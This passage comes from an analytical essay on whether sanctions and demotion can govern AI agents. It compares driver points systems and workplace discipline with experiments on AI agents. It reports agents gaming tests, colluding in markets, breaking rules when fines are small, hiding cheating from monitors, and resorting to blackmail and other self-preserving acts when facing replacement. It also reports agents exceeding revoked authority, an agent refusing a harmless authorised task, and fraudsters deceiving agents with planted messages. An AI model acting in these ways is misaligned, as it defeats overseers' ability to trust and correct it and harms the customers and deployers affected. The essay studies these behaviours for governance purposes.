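| Notice of intent to suspend | −0.8% (not statistically significant) | −3.9% |
| Probation hearing, often with suspension | −11.6% | −12.0% |
| Further suspension for violating probation | −17.6% | −20.8% |

The crash figures cover six months for the letters and twelve for the hearing. The last row is less reliable because Marsh and Healey estimated it indirectly, from the crashes left after subtracting those used to calculate the hearing's effect.

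The untreated group is essential because drivers get a letter after an unusually bad spell, and many of them would do better the next year without one. The same applies to the retailer's refund agent. If it gets 1% of its 1,000 daily requests wrong, it makes ten errors on an average day but, by chance alone, 18 or more on about five days a year. If the retailer demotes the agent after one of those days, the agent's errors will probably fall by almost half the next day even if the demotion has no effect, and someone who looks only at the agent's own record will credit the demotion for the drop.

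California stopped leaving drivers untreated in late 1994, after a controversial crash. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), the DMV's director said the department believed the warning letters helped and so no longer needed the study. A few months later, Marsh and Healey reported that the second letter had no significant effect on crashes, possibly because the DMV had by then given both letters the same text, so drivers learned nothing new from the second.

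In 2005 the DMV started a new series of trials, in which it delayed treatment for the comparison group rather than withholding it. This time it also tested the wording of its letters, by sending some drivers the standard letter and others one based on the transtheoretical model, a theory of how people change their habits that therapists had used with alcoholics and drug users. Gebers (2009), in *Enhanced Negligent Operator Treatment Evaluation System Program Effectiveness Report #1*, analysed the records of 260,647 drivers and found that the new letters worked better. He estimated that the whole programme would prevent 1,310 crashes a year with the new letters and 1,001 with the standard ones.

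Both versions went to drivers with the same kind of driving record, so the difference in their effects must come from how drivers reacted to what they read. That reaction could be deterrence, correction, or both.

These reactions wear off. In Marsh and Healey's data, the first letter's effect on crashes did not last beyond six months, and the hearing's effect stopped growing after nine or ten months. In Ontario, Redelmeier and colleagues (2003) found that a driver's risk of a fatal crash was about 35% lower in the month after a traffic conviction, but the benefit lasted only about two months. A spending cap on a refund agent, however, still blocks the same payments a year later, unless somebody has changed the rule.

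Masten and Peck (2004), in *Problem driver remediation*, pooled 35 studies of 106 measures for problem drivers. They reported effects in standard deviations, which describe how much drivers normally differ from one another. On average, the measures reduced crashes by 0.03 standard deviations and violations by 0.06, which is very little for any one driver. License suspension or revocation had the largest effects, at 0.11 for crashes and 0.19 for violations, while handing out educational material had no effect.

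Letters cost so little that even a small effect can be worthwhile. Gebers estimated that California's programme spent $690 for each crash prevented with the new letters, far less than even a minor crash costs.

Masten and Peck warn that much or all of the effect of suspension may come from people driving less (restriction) or more carefully (deterrence) while it lasts. Neither means that the driver is any better when she gets her licence back. Marsh and Healey's evidence also suggests this. In 1988 the DMV began suspending about half of the drivers who came to a hearing, up from 3%, and the hearings seemed to become more effective. But the DMV also made individual hearings longer at the same time, so suspension may not explain all of the improvement.

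Reduced exposure is also the most dependable benefit of demoting an AI agent, but it can make a deployer think the agent has improved when it hasn't. Suppose the refund agent makes one error in every hundred payments. If a demotion cuts the payments it makes alone from 800 a day to 600, its unsupervised errors fall from eight to six. Its error rate is unchanged, but the retailer will see this only if it counts errors per payment and compares payments of the same kind.

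### Drivers who ignore a ban

Suspension works much less well on people who have already driven without a licence. In 1991 California began giving two points for driving while suspended, which had previously carried none. Within a year, the share of drivers at the hearing stage who had a conviction for it rose from 8.8% to 49.2%. The change was meant to be tough, but it brought in many drivers who had little reason to care about suspension, the programme's main threat.

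Marsh and Healey found little or no reduction in crashes among drivers who had been caught driving while suspended, but a highly significant reduction among the others. Only 18% of the first group came to their hearings, compared with 42% of the rest. Marsh and Healey point out that the extra points led to an actual or threatened suspension for people who had already driven while suspended. They recommended dropping the points or dealing with these drivers outside the points system. Gebers found preliminary evidence of the same problem more than a decade later.

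CalMatters' *License to Kill*, an investigation based on vehicular manslaughter cases, found that the California DMV routinely lets people with long histories of dangerous driving keep their licences. Because it started from fatal cases, it can't show how often the system fails overall, but it does show a different kind of failure, in which the DMV has a driver's record and doesn't act on it.

A refund agent can get around a cap on its payments if it can issue gift cards through another tool, just as a banned driver who still has a car can keep driving. Repeated attempts to do so are a reason to check the cap as well as add points to the agent's record.

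### Removing the worst drivers

Selection depends on whether recorded offences identify the people who will crash, and they do to a modest extent. Three of the studies that Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño pooled are actually about this question, which is a flaw in their analysis but makes the studies useful here. Diamantopoulou and colleagues (1997) predicted future crashes in Victoria, Australia, best when they included a driver's earlier offences. In British Columbia, Chen and colleagues (1995) found that drivers with more past crashes later had more crashes. Gebers and Peck (2003) used Californian driving records to improve the identification of drivers involved in crashes by 14.9%.

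A fixed threshold still misclassifies many drivers. Gebers notes that some California drivers with too few points for a hearing are more likely to crash than those who qualify for one, and recommends finding other ways to identify these higher-risk drivers.

Bourgeon and Picard's *Point-Record Driving Licence and Road Safety* (2007) presents an economic model in which a points system combines deterrence with removal. The system gives normal drivers a reason to take care, and it removes reckless drivers, who do not respond to that reason, from the road.

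A simplified version of the normal driver's decision shows why points can achieve more than a fine. When she has *n* points, her licence is worth *V(n)* to her, and each extra point lowers that value because it brings a ban closer. If an offence carries one point and a fine *F*, and the chance of being caught is *p*, then she commits the offence only when her gain from it is greater than

*p* × [*F* + *V(n)* − *V(n + 1)*].

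If a driver has a 1% chance of being caught, the fine is €100 and the extra point costs her €900 in lost licence value, her expected penalty is €10, compared with €1 for the fine alone. If she discovers that the police catch only one offence in 500, the expected penalty falls to €2. This drop is the reasoning behind the claim that points lose their effect without enforcement. The same calculation suggests why drivers near the limit are more careful, since the next point costs them more.

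Reckless drivers ignore this calculation, but they collect points faster and so spend more time banned. Under a rule that bans a driver for six months after four offences within three years, someone caught every three months drives for a year, then loses her licence for six months, and so spends a third of her time banned. Someone caught every two years is never banned. If banned drivers stop driving, the mix of drivers on the road improves even though nobody drives more carefully.

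Removal, the second half of the model, transfers to AI agents because it works whether or not anyone responds to the threat. In Spain, removal could contribute little to the early fall in crashes because less than 1% of licences were suspended. A deployer that checks a large share of its agents' payments could benefit much more from removal, because far fewer failures would go undetected.

### Workers and pilots

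Progressive discipline is widely used, but there is little evidence that it works. Employers almost never assign warnings at random, and a dismissed worker disappears from the employer's records, so nobody finds out whether he would have improved. If 80 out of 100 clerks do better after a written warning, the warning may have worked, but they may also have just been having a bad month, or would have noticed their mistakes without it.

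The last-chance agreement is one of the few parts of the ladder whose outcomes have been studied separately. The employer takes back a worker it has dismissed, or keeps one it was about to dismiss, on the condition that another breach will mean dismissal. The agreement may also set other conditions, such as treatment for alcoholism.

Bamberger and Donahue's *Employee Discharge and Reinstatement* (1999) describes the consequences of last-chance agreements as mixed. One concern is moral hazard, which means that protection from a loss makes people less careful to avoid it. The threat of dismissal deters workers less if they expect a last chance and have not yet used it. When a reinstated worker does well, it is hard to tell whether deterrence or correction is the reason, because he faces a very strong threat of dismissal and may be getting treatment at the same time.

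A vendor has less reason to test the next version of its AI agent properly if it knows the retailer will restore the agent's authority after every failure. Expecting reinstatement does not make the agent itself careless.

The evidence on pilots is no better. In *Actions Needed to Evaluate Changes to FAA's Enforcement Policy on Safety Standards* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FAA had not evaluated whether its Compliance Program was meeting its goals. Five years after the FAA began to favour training over punishment, no single office was responsible for overseeing the programme across the agency. The auditors recommended that the FAA assign that responsibility and evaluate the programme.

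The lenient approach may still work, but simple totals can't show whether it does. The number of enforcement cases should fall whether or not flying gets safer, because inspectors are supposed to bring fewer under the policy. The number of reported mistakes might rise because pilots have become more willing to report them, which would be a good sign. A better test would be to compare how often similar pilots repeat a breach after training and after a penalty. Even that comparison could favor training, because inspectors choose it for pilots who seem willing and able to improve, and those pilots would probably do better anyway.

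## Whether the prospect of demotion changes an AI agent's behaviour

AI agents can respond to the prospect of a sanction, but only under conditions that many deployed agents do not meet. The clearest example is a simulated market in which agents had profits to lose, remembered earlier rounds and were regularly told their standing. In other experiments, threats made little difference, and mentioning a small fine led some agents to break a rule they otherwise kept.

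### The case against deterrence

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines the tools that law and economics offer for controlling someone who acts on another's behalf. An employer can reward good results, penalise bad ones or end the relationship. Rewards and penalties appeal to self-interest, but AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence would deter them. A bad reputation deters only an agent that is sensitive to it.

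A developer could try to give an agent the missing self-interest, but Kolt thinks this might backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's, and the law of agency exists largely to deal with such conflicts. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Similarly, a refund agent that cared about staying at level 3 might handle requests more carefully, but it would also have a reason to hide its mistakes, which would spoil the record that the retailer uses to set its level.

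Kolt also argues that penalties often target the wrong problem. AI agents often cause harm because they cannot do the task, whereas disloyalty is often the cause when people act for others. One example in the article is a customer service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation. If the refund agent misreads the returns policy in this way, threatening it with demotion would not correct the error.

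Lack of memory is another obstacle. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) proposes rules for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, and points out that many agents remember nothing from one interaction to the next. An agent sanctioned in one round may not know about it in the next. Unlike a driver who remembers last month's speeding ticket, a refund agent that starts each of its 1,000 daily requests afresh does not remember the previous one.

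Johnson concludes that the system itself must enforce sanctions by controlling what the agent can access. The proposal still includes a ladder of sanctions, from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to bans, and it lets agents and their operators look up their current standing. The ladder should deter agents that have a memory and operators who pay attention, and contain the damage from the rest. This division is sensible but untested, because Johnson's simulation of the rules with 100 agents never used the sanctions.

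### Why a goal may be enough

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, reply that incentives can work on an agent that has no fear or other feelings. An agent that pursues a goal already adapts to whatever hinders it. If one method fails it tries another, and if a tool is slow it looks for a faster one. A penalty is another hindrance, so a competent agent should avoid whatever brings it on. They point out that even bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins.

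They argue that an agent can respond to a penalty if the penalty affects its ability to reach its goals and it learns of the penalty while working. It does not need to have been trained on the penalty or to respect the law. They invite sceptics to try an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, though such a demonstration is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

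They add that the penalty has to fall on the right agent. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame for what either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. AI agents raise this problem because they run as many copies and can create further agents to help them. If the retailer runs five copies of its refund agent and demotes one, the other four lose nothing.

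These conditions are harder to meet than they sound. Suppose the refund agent's goal is to resolve the request it is handling. A demotion next week does not affect that request. Even after the demotion, the agent can resolve a $200 request by passing it to a member of staff. Arbel and colleagues may be right that goal-directed agents respond to incentives, but this demotion gives the agent no reason to change its behaviour.

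A sanction could influence an agent's later behaviour in three ways. The deployer can put text about it in the agent's context, meaning the instructions and other material the model reads while it works. The developer can use records of sanctions to train the model. Or the sanction can fall on the deployer or developer, which gives that company a reason to change the agent. Most of the experiments test the first method, which is also the closest equivalent to the threat a driver faces.

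### A market where sanctions reduced collusion

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a full sanction ladder on AI agents that ran firms in Cournot competition, where firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Each market had two firms and two products. In every round, each agent chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and the price of a product fell as the two firms made more of it.

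The agents could not talk to each other, but they could still end up dividing the market. In the sample prompt, a firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50. If its rival's costs are reversed, each firm can make the product that costs it less and leave the other to its rival. This raises both firms' profits and the prices customers pay.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared each market with a competitive benchmark, in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. They measured how much the firms specialised and how much one firm dominated each product. They then scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run counted as severe if, for example, specialisation was more than 150% above the benchmark.

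The sanctions were meant to satisfy a simple condition,

*pS* ≥ Δπ.

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction, and *S* is the expected loss if it does. Suppose a firm earns $1,000 a round by competing and $1,300 by colluding, so Δπ is $300. A fine of 35% of its profit costs it $455, which deters it only if the chance of a fine is at least 66%. The chance must be at least 31% for a fine of 75%, and at least 23% for a fine of 100%.

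The experiment used those three percentages, with a minimum fine of $200. Sanctions started with a warning that cost nothing, moved to fines that rose with repeated violations, and ended with suspension, which set the firm's production to zero for a fixed period, such as five rounds. A program with fixed thresholds detected suspicious patterns and applied the sanctions. Firms could earn credits for good conduct and use them to reduce a fine.

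The experiment compared this system with a market that had no rules and with one where the prompt banned collusion but nobody enforced the ban. It used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. Each pair ran 15 times under each system, for a total of 90 runs per system.

| | No rules | Written ban | Sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
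| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban had little effect overall, and when both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, the score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

This is strong evidence that sanctions can change what agents do, because the restrictions themselves can't explain the result. Fines did not directly alter the quantities the agents chose, and a suspension makes a market more concentrated while it lasts, since only one firm is producing.

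These runs are weaker evidence about the effect of the prospect of a sanction alone. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. At least one sanction occurred in 81 of the 90 runs, and the first took effect around the fifth round on average. So most of these agents were responding to penalties they had already received as well as to ones they could expect.

The notices make it even harder to tell what worked. Every round, each agent read its current status and how to recover its standing, and a firm under penalty also saw its fine rate and the total it had paid. The recovery advice was to diversify across products, which is close to what the experiment measured. Agents under the written ban were also told not to specialise, but no firm was told that its current pattern was a problem. Separating the effect of the threat from that of the feedback would require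 more runs with the same notices and no fines.

These agents also had everything that Arbel and colleagues require. They had instructions to maximise long-run profit, so a fine set back their goal. They could see the last 30 rounds, kept notes for themselves, and could see their current standing in the notice. A refund agent with no profit goal, no memory and no notice would not meet these requirements. If demotion doesn't set back any goal the agent is pursuing, *S* is zero, and no amount of monitoring will satisfy the inequality.

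### When a penalty becomes a price

The same inequality suggests that a weak penalty could do harm, because the agent could infer from it that breaking the rule is worthwhile. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found this effect in several of the twelve models it tested. Each model acted as a purchasing assistant in a company's Slack chat and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. It was instructed to keep costs down and told that state regulation required large purchases to come from suppliers with a particular environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered faster.

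When the instructions required a certified supplier and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models chose one every time. Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell in seven models, including Gemini 3 Flash (from 100% to 34%) and Gemma 4 31B (from 100% to 48%). The other five, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, still complied every time.

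The fine equalled the saving, so an agent that cared only about money would break the rule unless an audit was certain. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for being late.

The agents did not consistently weigh the expected fine against the cost of complying either. In another version, the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, but the instructions also said that using a certified supplier was not mandatory. The expected fine was far higher than the cost of complying, yet Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time. The statement that certification was optional may have influenced its choices more than the expected fine did.

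These fines would have fallen on the company, so the experiment does not show how agents weigh a penalty on themselves. It still suggests a risk for the retailer, because a refund agent told that three overpayments in a week lead to demotion may infer that the first two carry no penalty. It is probably better to give the agent the refund rule but not the demotion schedule.

### Threats, pressure and clearer instructions

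There is little evidence for the popular idea that language models do better work under threat. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) added threats and offers of money to difficult multiple-choice questions. The threats ranged from reporting the model to HR to shutting it down and replacing it, and the offers went up to a trillion dollars. They tested five models on 198 science questions and 100 engineering questions, asking each question 25 times with each prompt.

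Neither threats nor tips meaningfully improved overall accuracy. On single questions, a changed prompt could raise accuracy by up to 36 percentage points or lower it by up to 35, but there was no way to predict which. The shutdown threat, written as an email, lowered the scores of two Gemini models on the engineering questions because they responded to the email instead of answering the questions.

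These models are now old, and the test measured knowledge and reasoning rather than obedience to rules. Threatening a model cannot give it a fact it lacks. But many refund errors also happen because the model lacks a fact, so the result supports Kolt's point about competence.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, studied conduct by giving coding agents 20 small tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The agents had to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but knew that a task counted as complete only when every test passed. An agent cheated if it edited the test file or wrote code that gave the answer the faulty test expected.

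In their main experiment, Ozer and Nti measured how often five models cheated across 600 attempts. They put some agents under no pressure, told others that they had failed repeatedly, and threatened others with shutdown. They also told half of the agents in each group that a human auditor would review every file change. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Neither the pressure nor the mention of an auditor had a statistically significant effect after correction for testing multiple hypotheses.

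Threats and audits may still have an effect despite this result. The two Claude models never cheated, so an audit could reduce cheating in only the other three models. Ozer and Nti also included the shutdown threat as pressure that might increase cheating, not as a penalty for it. This difference matters to a deployer because if the retailer threatens to demote its agent for leaving requests unresolved, it gives the agent a reason to pay doubtful claims.

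Adding a single sentence to the instructions, saying that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, worked much better than either. With that sentence, seven models made a total of 280 attempts without cheating, although five of them had cheated in at least 65% of their earlier attempts. Ozer and Nti added this condition after the main experiment, but the difference is too large to be chance.

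The three models that cheated in the main experiment identified the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases, so the cheating was not simply a failure of competence. Their reasoning usually described the test as wrong, but they acted to pass it anyway. Kolt's contrast between motive and competence leaves out this kind of failure, in which an agent has two instructions and follows the wrong one. The remedy is to tell the agent which instruction takes priority.

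The coding instruction worked well, whereas the written ban had little effect in the simulated market. One likely reason is that the coding instruction resolved a conflict, while agents under the ban were still told to maximise their firms' profits. The coding agents could also see exactly which action the rule excluded. An agent choosing quantities may not realise that its choices divide the market until it receives a notice saying so.

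A deployer can't learn whether demotion would deter an agent by asking the agent, because a model's answers about itself are a poor guide to how it will behave. In a separate part of the study, Ozer and Nti described work problems and asked models whether they would take a shortcut. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it, but it cheated in most of its coding attempts.

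Usman's *Under Pressure* (2026) tested a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, on coding tasks that were impossible to solve properly. Under a "pressure" prompt, 11 of 20 responses contained words associated with shortcuts, compared with none under a calm prompt. But the pressure prompt explicitly allowed a narrow shortcut. Under a different prompt, which included a threat to cancel the project, only 2 of 20 responses contained such words, which could easily be chance. Usman concludes that explicit permission was a stronger trigger than general stress.

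Experiments in which agents punish each other are also discouraging. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by contributing nothing. People usually contribute more when players can pay to punish each other. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that the option to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of nine models.

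*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found slightly lower contributions with punishment. One possible explanation it gives is that some of the models punished players who had contributed a lot, which gives nobody a reason to contribute. A 32-billion-parameter model was more likely to punish those who contributed little. These games therefore test how well agents punish as well as how they respond to punishment. In the simulated market, by contrast, a fixed program chose whom to punish, and each firm could read the reason.

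### Agents that have already lost authority

To learn whether the threat of demotion deters its refund agent, a retailer would need to run the agent on the same requests with and without a notice that errors could reduce its authority. None of these experiments makes that comparison. The closest ones study what agents do when they have already lost authority or encounter a notice that denies them access.

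*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports an experiment in which the ownership of a service changed while an agent was working on it, so the agent's permission no longer covered the task. When nothing signalled the change, every model usually finished the task anyway. The researchers then gave the agents a tool for checking their current status. A GPT model used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. The other models used the tool in at most half of their runs, and their behaviour changed little.

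This is a problem for Johnson's idea of letting agents look up their own standing, because most of these models often did not do so. The researchers also tested a protected route that checked permission at the moment of the action, so no unauthorised action was possible on that route. A deployer that wants the agent to know about a demotion should put the notice where the agent will read it without having to look it up.

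Agents sometimes obey a notice that nothing enforces. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a message denying them access. The login worked and the task was harmless, so the message was the only reason to stop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refused to continue even though its prompt said it had authorisation, because it treated the server's message as more authoritative. This agent had only two trials per condition, too few to show how often it would do the same in practice.

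Telling an agent its limits is useful even if it doesn't care whether it is demoted. A refund agent that knows it is at level 2 can tell a customer straight away that a $200 refund needs a person's approval, instead of promising the money and then failing to send it.

Proposals to demote AI agents for their conduct are becoming more common, but testing has not kept pace. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes reducing an agent's authority when evidence about its behaviour no longer supports the trust placed in it, even if the model and its tools have not changed. The paper did not test this part of the proposal experimentally.

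### Training on sanctions

Training can overcome the memory problem because it changes the model itself. Developers adjust the model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Arbel and colleagues point out that this builds responses to incentives into the model. An agent could then avoid an error in every future conversation without reading about a penalty each time.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest using the records from their simulated market in this way, and describe two methods that they have not tried. One trains the model to copy the actions of firms that complied. For a refund agent, that would mean training on correctly handled requests. The other rewards the model for profit minus penalties, so a refund agent would lose points for every sanction.

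Training a model to copy good refund decisions corrects its behaviour by making it better at those decisions. A model that learns to minimise sanctions may become better at making good decisions, or at avoiding detection. Ozer and Nti mention earlier research in which models learned to hide cheating from monitors that read their reasoning. Copying correct decisions therefore looks safer, although someone has to check that the decisions are correct.

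Training can also teach a rule that is too narrow or too broad. Arbel and colleagues compare this to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, which may teach it that the bedroom is allowed. A model penalised only for overpaying customers might learn to refuse doubtful claims even when they are valid. The retailer would see fewer overpayments and might restore the agent to level 3, even though more customers were being denied money they were owed.

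Experiments give some support to Kolt's warning about shutdown. In tests by Anthropic, models that faced replacement in a simulated workplace sometimes resorted to blackmail. Developers didn't have to build in a fear of replacement, since an agent can't finish its task once it's switched off. For the same reason, an agent might resist losing a payment tool it needs for its task. But the blackmail tests don't show how agents respond to a lower refund limit, which is a much milder change than replacement.

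Training can also reduce this behaviour. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training on examples of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI had cut the blackmail rate in its test from 65% to 19%, and that newer Claude models were at or near zero. The article argues that the same motive will reappear in other forms, citing other misconduct that Anthropic found in later tests, such as secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. That misconduct may well have different causes, and helping with fraud doesn't obviously protect the model.

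A deployer can avoid much of the risk by not threatening the agent. A cap enforced at the gateway works even if the agent isn't told about it. If the agent needs to know its limit, the deployer can state it without presenting it as a punishment.

### Sanctions on the deployer or developer

The third route does not depend on the agent's psychology because it acts on an organisation, which can remember a penalty and has money to lose. In Johnson's proposal, the system notifies the operator once an agent reaches the higher levels of the ladder, and the operator can then pause the agent, fix the problem and restart it. The agent's behaviour changes because the operator has repaired it, even if the agent never learns of the sanction.

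Arbel and colleagues accept that the law should hold people responsible for their AI agents, but think this will not be enough. The responsible person may be abroad or unable to pay, and even a careful one cannot predict or watch everything an agent does. They compare relying only on human liability to a world in which the law could punish employers for their employees' crimes but could not punish the employees.

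Arbel and colleagues think AI agents will need money and computing power for almost any goal, and that the law can use this need as leverage. They propose a new kind of company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property and pay damages, so its agents would have resources to lose. Kolt worries that agents with resources of their own would put themselves before the people they work for. Both could be right, since an agent that protects its assets by obeying the law might also protect them from its owner.

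The retailer does not need to settle this, because it controls the gateway, keeps the log and can replace the agent. It therefore has far more power over the agent than a court would have over a stranger's agent, and it has legal reasons to use that power. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that incidents of agents exceeding their instructions are now well known, so a company can't excuse itself by saying that its agent was unpredictable. In their view, a responsible director could not approve an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow the company to revoke it.

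Developers also face legal pressure. Blycha and colleagues cite California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, which alleges that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Suits like this may affect how developers build agents in general, but they are too slow and broad to correct a particular refund agent.

A contract can tie the incentive more directly to the failure. Suppose the retailer pays its software vendor 50 cents for every refund request that the agent resolves without help. If moving the agent from level 3 to level 2 sends 200 requests a day to staff, the vendor loses $100 a day until it fixes the problem and the retailer restores the agent's authority. The vendor wants the money and will remember why it lost it, so it can respond to the demotion even if the agent can't. The vendor would also gain from hiding the agent's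 failures, so the retailer should keep the log itself.

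## Proportionality: matching the cut in authority to the failure

A penalty for a person usually reflects how dangerous they are, how much they are to blame, how badly the penalty would hurt them and what others might learn from it. When demoting an AI agent, a deployer can ignore all of these except the danger and weigh it against the useful work the demotion would lose, so the size of the demotion can partly be calculated.

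### How the human systems set a penalty

In a points system, the penalty depends mainly on the type of offence, but some offences carry a range of points. Britain's range for speeding, for example, lets the court consider how fast the driver was going. The penalty can also depend on the outcome. Careless driving normally carries 3 to 9 points, but a careless driver who kills someone faces a different charge, a compulsory ban and up to five years in prison.

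US federal agencies weigh many more considerations when they discipline an employee. In 1981 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, listed twelve of them in *Douglas v. Veterans Administration*. The board gave these "Douglas factors" no fixed weights, and not all of them matter in every case. Most have some use in deciding how much authority to take from an AI agent, though often for a different reason.

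| Douglas factor | What remains of it for an AI agent |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Nature and seriousness of the offence, including intent | Seriousness, without the intent |
| 2. Job level and duties, such as handling money | The agent's current authority |
| 3. Past disciplinary record | Earlier failures, if the same system made them |
| 4. Past work record, including length of service | The past failure rate, with no credit for loyalty |
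| 5. Effect on the employee's ability to do the job and on supervisors' confidence | The failure rate to expect from now on |
| 6. Consistency with penalties for other employees | Very little, since agents have no claim to equal treatment |
| 7. Consistency with the agency's table of penalties | Predictable rules for staff and vendors |
| 8. Notoriety of the offence and damage to the agency's reputation | Part of the loss from a failure |
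| 9. Whether the employee had clear notice of the rule | Whether the agent's instructions contained the rule, as a clue to the cause |
| 10. Potential for rehabilitation | Whether someone can repair the agent |
| 11. Mitigating circumstances, such as stress or provocation | Whether hostile input or unusual conditions caused the failure |
| 12. Whether another penalty would deter such conduct | Whether a narrower cut would contain the harm |

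The FAA uses something closer to a grid. Once a case goes to legal enforcement, the agency's lawyers consider how severe the violation was and whether the pilot acted carelessly, recklessly or intentionally. These two factors set a range for the suspension or fine, and the circumstances determine where in that range the penalty falls. For example, the FAA treats corrective action as a mitigating factor if it goes beyond the legal minimum, corrects the violation and aims to prevent another. Its lawyers also consider whether the violator is a small business.

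In Britain, a driver who reaches 12 points can ask the court to shorten or waive the resulting ban because it would cause "exceptional hardship". Almost any ban causes some hardship, so ordinary hardship is not enough, and losing a job does not automatically qualify. Courts may give more weight to harm to other people, such as employees whose jobs depend on the driver or a disabled relative who needs lifts. The driver cannot argue that the offences were minor, or rely on the same circumstances again within three years.

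### Blame, hardship and marginal deterrence

Desert, the idea that people should get the penalty they deserve, explains why the FAA treats an intentional violation more harshly than a careless one, even if both endanger the same aircraft. But desert gives a deployer no reason to restrict software that has no fears or desires.

If the response doesn't depend on what the agent deserves, some facts that would reduce a person's penalty become reasons to restrict the agent. A clerk who pays a false claim because a skilled fraudster deceived him is less to blame than one who didn't bother to check, and would normally get a milder penalty. But if a fraudster deceives the refund agent with a message, the same message will probably work again, and on every other copy of the agent. The retailer should therefore restrict the agent at once, however clever the trick was.

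The retailer should set the cut in authority by how much the fault can be expected to cost in future, which also keeps luck from affecting the sanction. Suppose two copies of the agent misread the returns policy in the same way, and one overpays by $40 and the other by $2,000 because of the customers they happened to get. They are equally likely to overpay next time, so they should lose the same authority.

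Hardship has no direct equivalent for an agent, since losing a payment tool doesn't hurt it. But the British courts' concern for other people still applies. If a demotion makes customers wait three days for their refunds, the retailer should always count that delay as a harm caused by the demotion, not only in exceptional cases.

Marginal deterrence means keeping the penalty for a worse offence higher than the penalty for a lesser one, so that an offender always has something left to lose. The economist George Stigler gave the standard example in 1970: if a thief will lose a hand for stealing $5, he may as well steal $5,000. This reasoning works only on someone who compares the penalties, so an AI agent with no stake in its authority will not overpay by $5,000 just because the penalty for overpaying by $50 is already the loss of all its authority.

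The people around the agent may well compare penalties, though. If the retailer switches the agent off after any reported error, the vendor and the staff who rely on it have a reason to hide small errors. A vendor should therefore face a heavier penalty for hiding a failure than for the failure itself. Similarly, the FAA generally forgoes enforcement against a company it regulates when it accepts the company's prompt disclosure of an apparent violation and the company fixes the problem.

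### Cause, reversibility and recurrence

Since the retailer can't use culpability to decide which authority to cut, the most useful fact is the cause of the failure. If the model misread the returns policy, the error will recur on similar requests, so the retailer should require approval for those requests until someone corrects the misreading.

Hostile input makes the past failure rate a poor guide, because a fraudster chooses how often to try and how much to ask for. A cap on total daily payments helps because it limits each day's losses however often the trick works. The hostile text may also outlast the conversation. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes that a company's agents share one set of written files, and acknowledges that every agent would reread any hostile text in those files on every call. Demoting only the agent that first received the message would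 then leave the others exposed.

An agent may not need demoting when a faulty tool caused the failure. Suppose the payment service reports an error after sending the money, and the agent retries the refund. The retailer should block that service for every agent that uses it, but it has no new reason to doubt this agent's judgment of refund claims.

The crash of a Pony.ai driverless test car in California in October 2021 had a cause of this kind. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, federal investigators traced the crash to tiny rounding errors that a diagnostic check could mistake for an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. California quickly took away the company's permit. The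 federal regulator later decided that the three affected vehicles did not have to stay off the road permanently, because Pony.ai had corrected the code.

Sometimes an agent fails because it has a permission it never needed. If the refund agent can also change customers' addresses, and changes one by mistake, the retailer should remove that permission permanently. Even if the mistake was a fluke, the retailer gains nothing by leaving the permission in place.

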